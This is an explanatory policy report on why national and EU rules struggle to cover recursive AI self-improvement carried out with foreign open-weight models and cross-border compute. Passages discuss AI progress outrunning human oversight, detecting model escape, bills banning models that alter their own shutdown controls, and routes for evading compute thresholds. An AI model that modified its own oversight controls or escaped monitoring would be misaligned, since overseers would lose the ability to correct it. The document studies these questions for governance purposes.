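# Foreign open-weight models and cross-border research as gaps in national rules on self-improving AI

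## What self-improvement rules restrict and why borders matter

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI builds better AI, which is in turn better at building AI. The idea is decades old, but until recently nobody had a system that could attempt it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code inside the companies that build them, and lawmakers had begun to discuss limits. Early proposals include bills in California and the Human Control Over AI Act in the US Congress.

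A self-improvement rule is any law, bill or agreement that bans, caps, licenses or requires reports on autonomous successor training. In this kind of training, AI chooses, runs and judges the steps of training a new or updated model, with little or no human decision-making in between. Most of the proposed rules would come from a single country, or a single state within one, but the models, chips and researchers they concern are spread across many countries.

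### How a model is built, and how much of the work AI does

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a large network of simple arithmetic units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between these units, and they store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Developers first gather and clean a vast body of text and other data. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples while a training program adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

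Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Developers train the model on worked examples, or have it attempt tasks and reward good attempts. This stage needs less computing power (compute) but a great deal of human labour. Developers now replace some of that labour with synthetic data (tasks and answers that other models produce). Finally, the company builds software around the model and releases it as an online service or a download.

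AI already does a good part of this. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, writes more than 80% of its newly merged code. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The essay also describes an experiment in which Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, and the compute cost about $18,000, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people picked the problem and wrote the scoring scheme, so the research was only partly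 automated.

Full automation would add a loop in which each model helps produce its successor. For example, model A writes ten thousand programming problems, each with a test that a correct answer must pass. A attempts every problem many times, and a computer runs the tests. A training program then changes A's weights to make the kinds of attempts that passed more likely, producing model B. Both models then attempt problems that neither has trained on. If B scores higher, it replaces A and writes the next ten thousand problems.

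Developers already use the pieces of this loop, above all in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answers. Whether the loop counts as autonomous depends on what happens after the exam. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted the methods by who validates an improvement. In the first group, a person reviews each change. In the second, which nearly all the papers study, an automatic signal drives the training while a person audits outcomes and decides on deployment. In the third, the loop is closed, with no human review. This is awkward for a legislator, because the audited loop and the closed loop can run on the same chips with the same code. The difference may be one engineer who reads the exam results, or who gives approval without reading them.

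A closed loop also does not always amount to RSI. B may program better than A and still be no better at writing useful problems or designing a training method. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and stress that gains in an agent's abilities do not by themselves show that the improver has improved. A system can also improve itself without changing any weights. *ReSI* (2026) describes AIDE², a research agent in which each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. Chen and colleagues note that an agent can edit the software around its model in this way. A rule written in terms of training would not cover such edits.

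*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One of the 25 doubted that rules could draw the line well, warning that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it represents.

That danger is that AI progress accelerates beyond human oversight. Chan and colleagues use *r*, the returns to research effort, to describe when progress would accelerate. If AI did all AI research, progress would speed up with *r* above 1, because each round of progress would add research labour faster than new ideas got harder to find. The pace would stay constant if *r* were exactly 1 and slow if it were lower. The paper relies on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used limited historical data and found central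 values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

A lack of compute might hinder such an explosion, however. The limited data suggest that software advances alone could not produce one if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues regard this as unsettled. It matters greatly for borders because few organisations own a very large data centre, but many could rent or buy a small one.

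### Why nobody can recall published weights

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Most developers of such models do not also publish their code and data, so someone who downloads the weights usually cannot repeat the pre-training. They do not need to, because the loop described above starts from a finished model.

The download is also small. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper that argues for preserving governments' ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Although training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, running it takes a single cluster of a few chips.

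A company that serves a model online can update its safety filters, cut off a customer or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with downloaded weights, which users can copy, alter and share where the developer can't monitor them. Hosting sites can delete a model's page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. Developers can hide identifying patterns in the weights to help trace copies, but making those patterns survive later modification is an open problem.

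The same report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, put the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the best open ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the gap at "only several months", and Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate of four months. General capability scores are an imperfect guide to skill at AI research, so the lag in that skill could be longer or shorter. Chinese companies are among the main suppliers of open models, and some, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, use models to train models in their own pipelines.

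### Where a state's authority comes from

Territory is the clearest basis for jurisdiction. If a training loop runs in a data centre in Virginia, American law covers it, even when the customer who started it is in Singapore.

A state can also bind its own nationals and companies when they act abroad. Since October 2022, US rules have required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Congress could use the same approach to stop an American laboratory from running a self-improvement loop on rented machines in Malaysia, but the law would not bind the laboratory's Malaysian competitors.

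Market entry gives governments a third basis for regulating a company. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. This basis is weak for self-improvement because the loop runs before there is a product. A company could run a hundred rounds in private and sell only the last model, or sell none of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that requirements that begin at public deployment do not address the risks of automated AI research.

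Finally, a state may apply its rules to an item wherever it goes. The United States claims authority over advanced AI chips after they leave the country, and over some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A trader in a third country who resells these chips to a barred buyer breaks US law, even if no American takes part.

A country can claim extraterritorial reach, meaning authority over conduct abroad, based on nationality, market entry or the use of items it controls. To enforce that claim, it needs practical leverage, such as a bank account it can freeze or a supplier that will stop shipping. If a team in Jakarta has only Indonesian staff, uses a Chinese open-weight model and sells nothing, the United States can reach it only through its chips, and only if those chips are subject to US export controls.

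### The argument from gaps

The case against national self-improvement rules starts from teams like that one:

1. A national rule binds only the people, places, products and items within that state's authority.
2. Capable models, computers and know-how are available outside that authority.
3. People will use them there for autonomous successor training.
4. So the rule fails to stop the activity, or merely moves it.

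People who favour restraint make a similar argument. Barnett writes that a state that slows its development alone risks falling behind its rivals, and concludes that restraint must be global and verifiable by other states. Anthropic says that a pause by one laboratory would change which laboratory leads but little else. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development deliberately.

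Premise 1 is close to true by definition, though a country's authority can rest on broader grounds than the word "national" suggests. Premise 2 combines three claims of unequal strength, about models, computers and know-how. Models are the easiest of the three to obtain. Barnett reports that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres and that the majority are in the United States, though the number in smaller countries is growing fast. Fairly few researchers have the know-how to advance the frontier, but companies and independent groups keep publishing methods. A model that can itself do research would make the shortage of people matter less.

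Premise 3 is a prediction about motives. Whoever continues while others stop may take the lead, so the incentive to continue is plainly large. But some loops that a rule prevents in one country may not reappear in another, because a laboratory with thousands of staff, its investors and most of its customers in one place cannot move as easily as a one-terabyte file.

Whether these gaps make a national rule fail depends on what counts as failure. Countries keep taxing despite tax havens because a tax law succeeds if it collects most of the money. Some self-improvement rules could similarly succeed even if some activity escaped them, but others could not.

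### What a rule may be for

One aim of self-improvement rules is to slow the leading laboratories. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. A developer-based rule suits this aim. Such a rule applies because of who the developer is, for instance a company above a set revenue. It would fail if a foreign laboratory overtook the regulated ones or if a regulated laboratory moved its training to a subsidiary abroad, but not if a small foreign team worked with a model four months behind the frontier. Followers also gain some of their speed from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation spreads existing abilities but, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cannot directly advance the state of the art. Slowing the leaders might therefore slow the followers too, to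 the extent that they depend on copying.

Another aim is to prevent any dangerous self-improvement loop, anywhere. This calls for an activity-based rule, which applies to what someone does, whoever they are. A single gap may be enough to defeat this aim, since a catastrophically dangerous system built in any jurisdiction would, Barnett argues, threaten all of them. The gap also widens over time, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett cites. A training run that takes 90,000 chips today would, in two years, take 10,000 of the same chips at the low rate and 25 at the high rate, over the same number of weeks. With a range this wide, a government has little idea how long a limit based on chip counts would remain effective.

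A government may also want only to monitor self-improving AI. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, is an example, and its sponsors' summary lists no prohibitions. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides writes in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to track how well AI systems develop further AI models. Federal evaluators could ask companies that have testing agreements with the government for internal figures, including estimates of the work that AI completes without human review. An open-weight model in Jakarta would not make those figures wrong. As long as the leading laboratories are American, their reports would show roughly how far automation has gone anywhere. But the figures would be too low if a company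 moved its most automated work to a foreign subsidiary and left that work out of its answers.

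## California's bills and the Human Control Over AI Act: whom they would bind

On December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, two state senators introduced bills to slow recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna had announced a proposed federal ban in September, and by early December other members of Congress had their own frontier AI bills. None of these bills is law. The California bills are known mainly from announcements and press reports, and Khanna's from a summary he gave to CNBC, so the wording that determines whom they bind could still turn out differently.

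### Speed limits in California

The main California proposal is Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would cap the share of computing power that a company may devote to recursive self-improvement and require the company to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The California Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter. Companies would publish monthly reports on how much compute goes to safety and how much to new capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them.

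A day later, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reported that the emergency office could step in only after a finding that AI progress was accelerating enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. It could then restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay the internal deployment of new models, or require companies to spend a set percentage of their compute on reducing risk. This differs from a standing cap, which would bind from the first day. The Office of Sen. Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* gives no thresholds, so it does not settle which version is correct.

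A cap on the share of compute used for self-improvement would also let a laboratory do more of that work whenever it bought more chips. Under a 10% cap, a laboratory with 200,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for self-improvement. If it then bought another 200,000 to serve customers, it could use 40,000, although its research would be no safer. The quarterly review could correct for this if the office kept lowering the percentage. The office would also need to decide which work counts as self-improvement, because an agent may write both training code and code for a customer product on the same chips.

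The waiting period is easier to check. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has already adopted a version of it, waiting 14 days before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. How much this would slow a laboratory depends on how fast its models follow one another. If each model took 120 days to build and started work on its successor at once, the laboratory would produce about six generations in two years. If work on the successor stopped during the wait, a 14-day rule would reduce that to about 5.4 generations and a 90-day rule to about 3.5. The real effect would be smaller, because the laboratory would keep working with its older model during the wait.

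Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would go further and pause RSI development. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that combines this moratorium with safety standards, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. The oversight measure would rely on outside evaluators that an earlier bill established. Neither account gives the length of the pause or a minimum size for the companies it would affect.

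Both senators were following Governor Gavin Newsom, who in November recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI developers, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and take the power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would also gain the power to cap the development and use of RSI. The recommendations bind nobody by themselves, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Even so, an ordinary California law passed during 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. An urgency law can take effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote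 in each house.

### The federal proposals

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban AI models that recursively self-improve or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Stan (2026) writes in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* that the ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The Next Web, which published the article, had not seen the bill.

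According to the summary, the ban would depend on what a model does, whoever built it, but the new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, regulate the advanced chips that the laboratories use, and receive reports from independent auditors stationed inside every frontier laboratory. A start-up outside the four companies could therefore break the ban without an auditor there to notice. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. For foreign developers, the bill mostly asks the administration to seek enforceable agreements and targeted export controls, and Khanna has written to Chinese laboratories directly.

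The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development. The draft sets no fixed limit itself. The center could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) conclude in *The strongest AI bills yet* that these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the first bill to tackle self-improvement directly, although Khanna had announced his ban two months earlier. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and they consider this delay its biggest problem. Two other bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would also let the government block dangerous models, MONITOR through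 a full licensing system.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would regulate AI by capability. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI. The definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban has no exemption for small developers, and its coverage of easily modified systems could matter for open-weight models, which anyone can modify. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. If so, the ban would reach far beyond self-improvement.

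Reports from June 2026 of a five-year moratorium on self-improving AI are much harder to connect to a bill. PulseAugur's *Lawmakers eye regulation for AI-building-AI systems*, an AI-generated news summary, cites only a Forbes column by Lance Eliot and gives no bill number, sponsor or term of years. Congress received a moratorium bill that month, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), but its stated purpose doesn't mention self-improvement. It would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes safeguards, rather than for five years. The five-year moratorium is best treated as commentary unless a bill text is found.

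All bills of the current Congress lapse when it ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### What the existing state laws count

Three states have already passed laws on frontier developers, and the new bills build on the categories in them. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, as the first such law in the country. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started to train such a model, and has itself used or intends to use that much compute. A *large* frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates,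 in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now uses the same revenue figure. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 instead covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, and it counted a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Illinois's SB 315, also due to take effect in 2027, applies to large frontier developers too, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of them.

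One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips running for three months. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used about one-thirtieth of that computation. It had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total was around 3.3 × 10^24. Later models are larger, but V3 was already good enough to compete with American models.

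The threshold now misses even some models at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations as SB 53 does, those models are not frontier models under California law. The company would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the duties for each frontier model would not apply to the others. Automated research makes the count even less informative, because SB 53's list of what to include does not mention the compute that agents use to design experiments, write code or generate synthetic data. A laboratory could use ten times as much compute to search for a better training method as it uses for the final run.

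None of the three laws caps self-improvement. They require published safety frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the office that would set Becker's limits already has some of the information it would need. The laws give no one the power to order companies to slow down. In September 2026 legislators from all three states, including sponsors of these laws, instead urged them to do so in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026).

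### Regulating developers or regulating activities

The best-known case for developer-based rules is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan. They propose that rules apply to a company based on its own features, such as very large spending on AI research and development, instead of the features of a single model.

One of their reasons is that training compute is a poor measure of a model's danger and soon becomes outdated. New methods let developers get more out of smaller training runs, and a company could split or reshape its training to stay below a threshold. Kaplan's figures, published a year and a half later, support this point. Another reason is that many risks arise from how a company works, including how it protects its algorithmic secrets, what it lets models do internally, and whether it can detect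 that a model has escaped. Self-improvement fits this description well because it happens inside the company across many models and experiments. A developer-based rule also spares students and start-ups, and a regulator can realistically inspect five or ten companies.

Becker's bill would bind five laboratories. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down advanced models, according to a POLITICO report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026).

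The main objection is that dangerous capability may not stay with large companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works as long as money is a good proxy for being near the frontier. That proxy weakens when a small team can start from free weights that are a few months behind and use them for much of the research. Revenue is an especially slow signal, because SB 53 uses the previous year's figure and a new laboratory with $10 billion from investors but no product would have no revenue. A spending threshold would cover that laboratory sooner.

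Becker's "five fastest" test would not go out of date as a dollar figure can, because the list changes as companies overtake one another. But someone has to measure speed, and laboratories that want to avoid the rule have a reason to make their progress look slow. The sixth-fastest laboratory, which the rule would not cover, could hire from the other five. If one of the five were a Chinese company and California could not enforce its order against it, the rule would in practice bind only four.

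Despite these weaknesses, the approach could still help slow the frontier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that limits on American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and weaker algorithms to steal. If so, a rule for a few laboratories would affect some developers it does not bind, though it would do little to slow a foreign laboratory that could make progress on its own.

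Developers can't avoid an activity-based rule by staying under a size limit, but the rule has to define the activity, and the existing definitions disagree. Newsom's recommendations describe RSI as a scenario in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Read literally, that definition would exclude any project in which an engineer approved a single step. Becker's bill, as Focal News first described it, covers AI systems that build more capable successors and doesn't mention whether people take part. That could include ordinary work at every leading laboratory, where models already write most of the code. The SAFE draft avoids some of this difficulty by letting the regulator decide how much human oversight must remain. A company could not escape the rule just by having someone click "approve", but officials would have to judge whether the oversight was meaningful.

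### How far California can reach

The US Constitution limits a state more tightly than it limits Congress. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between states and with foreign countries, and courts have long read it as also restricting state laws that burden such trade. This is a practical problem for state AI laws because the laboratories' chips are often outside the state. xAI, for example, has its largest data centers around Memphis, Tennessee.

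In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if it has large effects elsewhere. California could probably use the same approach to set conditions on AI models sold there. Those conditions would do little about a model that a laboratory uses only internally, since it isn't sold.

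*Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015) is closer to the example of the student with rented chips. California once required sellers of fine art to pay the artist 5% of the price if the sale took place in California *or* the seller lived there. A federal appeals court struck down the part that applied to sales in other states by California residents. By analogy, a laboratory could argue that being based in San Francisco does not subject its Tennessee training runs to California law. California would reply that the staff who start, watch and approve those runs work in San Francisco, so much of the regulated conduct takes place in the state. States can also sometimes regulate what their residents do elsewhere. In *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941), the Supreme Court let Florida punish a resident for illegal sponge diving even if he had been outside state waters, because the state had a legitimate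 interest and no federal law conflicted.

Federal foreign policy also limits whom California can bind. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies sold in Europe, including those sold by related companies, because it interfered with agreements the president was making with European governments. If the United States negotiated with China over self-improving AI, a California rule on Chinese developers, or on American companies' subsidiaries abroad, could face the same objection.

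Congress could also take away California's power to regulate AI development. In June 2026 a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Grande 2026, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Becker's caps would clearly fall under that ban. By December attitudes in Congress had shifted, and Hashim and colleagues note that none of SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER would override stronger state laws.

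Congress can regulate conduct abroad, but courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless its text indicates otherwise. A single sentence in Khanna's bill could therefore determine whether an American company may use a subsidiary in Dublin to do work that the bill prohibits in the United States.

### Six actors

The differences between the drafts are easier to see when each is applied to the same hypothetical cases. A San Francisco laboratory is among the five fastest, has revenue of several billion dollars, has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and owns a research subsidiary in Dublin. A developer in Hangzhou publishes the weights of its models. A Berkeley student downloads those weights and runs an autonomous training loop on 64 chips rented in Malaysia. A university team in Toronto and Tokyo does similar work on its own machines, as does a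 start-up in Austin, Texas, with 20 employees and little revenue.

| Actor | Becker bill | McNerney pause | Newsom recommendations | Khanna ban | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with no cap |
| Dublin subsidiary | Only if the group's compute counts | Doubtful | Unclear | Only if the text reaches abroad | Only if it trains a frontier model itself |
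| Hangzhou developer | Only if among the five | Very unlikely | Perhaps, if it does business in California | No, apart from export controls and agreements | Only above 10^26 operations (with more duties above $500 million in revenue), and hard to enforce |
| Berkeley student | No | Probably | Probably | Probably | No |
| Toronto–Tokyo team | No | No | No | No | No |
| Austin start-up | No | No, unless it works in California | Perhaps, if it does business in California | Yes | No |

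The answers for the student depend on where the activity happens. The chips are in Malaysia, but the student writes the instructions, starts the loop and collects the results in Berkeley. A court could reasonably treat that as developing RSI technology in California, and as conduct inside the United States under a federal ban. SB 53 does not apply because the student's own compute is below its threshold of 10^26 operations, even if the Hangzhou developer exceeded that threshold when training the original model. Sixty-four H100 chips running for 30 days perform about 6.6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

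The student's loop might still go unnoticed, because neither bill's monitoring would include the student. Becker's monthly reports come only from the laboratories that his bill covers, and Khanna's auditors would work inside frontier laboratories. An investigator would need to learn about the loop from the cloud company in Malaysia, a published paper, or someone who knew about it.

The start-up could run the same loop as the San Francisco laboratory, with the same open weights, and Becker's bill would not cover it, whereas Khanna's would require it to stop until a federal agency existed and had approved its work. If the start-up became large enough to count among the five fastest, Becker's bill could in principle cover it, but California would then be regulating Texans who train models in Texas, and the start-up would have a good argument against the bill under the Commerce Clause.

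Nothing here reaches the Toronto–Tokyo team, which is in the same position as the team in Jakarta.

### What it would cost to widen the net

The gap left by the Dublin subsidiary is the easiest to close. SB 53 already adds up the revenue of a company and its affiliates, and a cap could add up their compute in the same way. Suppose the laboratory has 300,000 chips in the United States and 100,000 in Dublin, and the cap is 10%. A cap that counted only the American chips would let the company use 30,000 of them and all 100,000 in Dublin for self-improvement, while a cap on the whole group would limit it to 40,000 in total. The change would affect only a few companies, which already keep track of their chips because chips are their largest expense. Given *Garamendi*, Congress could write such a rule with less legal risk than California.

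Covering the start-up would take a federal law or similar laws in many states, as well as a much lower compute threshold. At 10^24 operations, running about 320 H100 chips for three months would trigger the rule. This would bring in well-funded start-ups and some university groups, perhaps too many to station auditors at each one. A licensing agency could instead register them and inspect a sample. This would need funding, and Becker has not yet worked out what independent evaluation would cost for five laboratories.

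Regulating the student would place a far greater burden on other people. Any threshold low enough to cover that month of training would also cover anyone who ran 22 chips for three months, including university departments, hobbyists and small companies throughout the country, most of them doing nothing dangerous. A broad definition would also require approval for much of the research that Chen and colleagues surveyed. If the definition were narrow, the student could avoid it by reading the test scores once a day.

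Enforcement would also have to shift from developers to the companies that rent out chips, because regulators cannot audit every student working at home. The cloud provider in this example is in Malaysia, so what Washington can require of it depends on customer checks and chip controls. A rule on publishing or downloading weights could also reach the student, but it would burden everyone who uses open models and raise free-speech objections.

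A lower threshold would make little practical difference for the Hangzhou developer and the Toronto–Tokyo team, because the United States would still need leverage over them or an agreement with their governments.

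## The EU AI Act and the White House testing framework applied to foreign open weights

The European Union's AI Act already covers the developer in Hangzhou, and it withdraws most of its concessions to open developers once a model is powerful enough. The Trump administration took the opposite approach in August 2026 with a voluntary testing framework that, according to people briefed on it, leaves out open-weight models altogether. Both affect how much a government learns about a foreign model before others start to build on it, though neither is a rule on self-improvement.

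### When the AI Act binds a foreign developer

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. DeepSeek therefore has duties under the Act when it posts weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, and a programmer in Paris can download them. A university team that publishes weights with no commercial purpose could argue that it has not placed them on the market.

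Some developers try to stay outside the Act's reach by excluding the EU from their licences, as Tencent does for several of its Hunyuan models. According to the guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out European use and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company takes on the provider's duties.

Article 2(12), the Act's best-known concession to open developers, exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences unless they fall into certain regulated categories. A system is the finished application, and the model is a component of it. Kazeeva argues in *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (2026) that the exemption is very limited, and that the Act never precisely defines open-source AI systems, which encourages companies to build "openish" ones. Articles 53 and 54 provide separate relief for models. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute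 the model, and must publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
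| Risk evaluation and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 operations, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. According to the Act's preamble, early notice matters most for open models because safety measures are harder to put in place once the weights are public.

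The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include its benchmark results, size and number of business users in the EU. The user count works poorly for open weights because people who download and run a model themselves do not register with anyone.

### On which side of the line DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash falls

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives enough detail to estimate the compute for the model's first, general training. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network but activates only a small fraction of them for each token. It uses 8 billion when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. The larger number is the right one for training, where the model has to predict every token. DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, so the rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

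6 × (16 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 operations.

This estimate is 43% of the EU threshold. It leaves out some computation, such as the separate training of the image-processing component, but the omissions would have to exceed the whole estimate for the model to reach the threshold.

Post-training and synthetic data could in principle do that, because both count towards the total. The preamble defines the total as all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. DeepSeek mostly kept synthetic text out of pre-training. It filtered out model-written material that added little information, and chose not to synthesise image data on a large scale. In post-training, automated pipelines produced synthetic tasks in bulk.

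V4.1-Flash could use about 5.7 × 10^24 more operations before reaching the threshold. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so the model could generate about 178 trillion tokens of synthetic data within that allowance. Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance faster, because generating an attempt and then training on it takes about eight operations per active parameter per token. The allowance would cover some 44 trillion tokens of attempts, almost as many as the model was first trained on. If a teacher model with four times as many active parameters generated the synthetic data, 44 trillion tokens would use up the allowance even without any training on them.

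V4.1-Flash is therefore probably below the threshold, though only DeepSeek can do the full calculation. If the model's licence meets the EU's conditions for open models, the company only has to have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training data, unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

Yet *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model matches closed frontier models on most benchmarks, though it still trails them on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. By the same formula, its initial training took only about 30% more computation than that of the much weaker V3. The EU's threshold, like California's, does not account for gains in efficiency. The Commission can lower it to 4 × 10^24 to include V4.1-Flash, but the next efficient model might fall below that too.

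### When a user becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original. For V4.1-Flash, this would be at least 1.4 × 10^24 operations, or about 460 H100 chips running for three months. That provider's duties then cover only the modification.

The Berkeley student with 64 rented chips would use less than 5% of that in a month, so publishing the result in Europe would not make the student a provider. The rule is sensible for ordinary fine-tuning, where a small change to a model usually makes a small difference, but it fits a self-improvement loop less well. An operator might treat each round as a separate modification of the previous round's model, so that no single round came near one third even if a hundred rounds together did. The Commission could insist on counting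 the rounds together, but it would first have to know that they belonged to one project.

### What the Code of Practice asks about self-improvement

The Act doesn't mention recursive self-improvement, but its Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, covers it. Developers of models with systemic risk can sign the Code to show that they are complying with the Act. Signatories must always assess the risk of loss of control, and the Code names models that autonomously create or improve AI systems as one possible source of that risk. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider.

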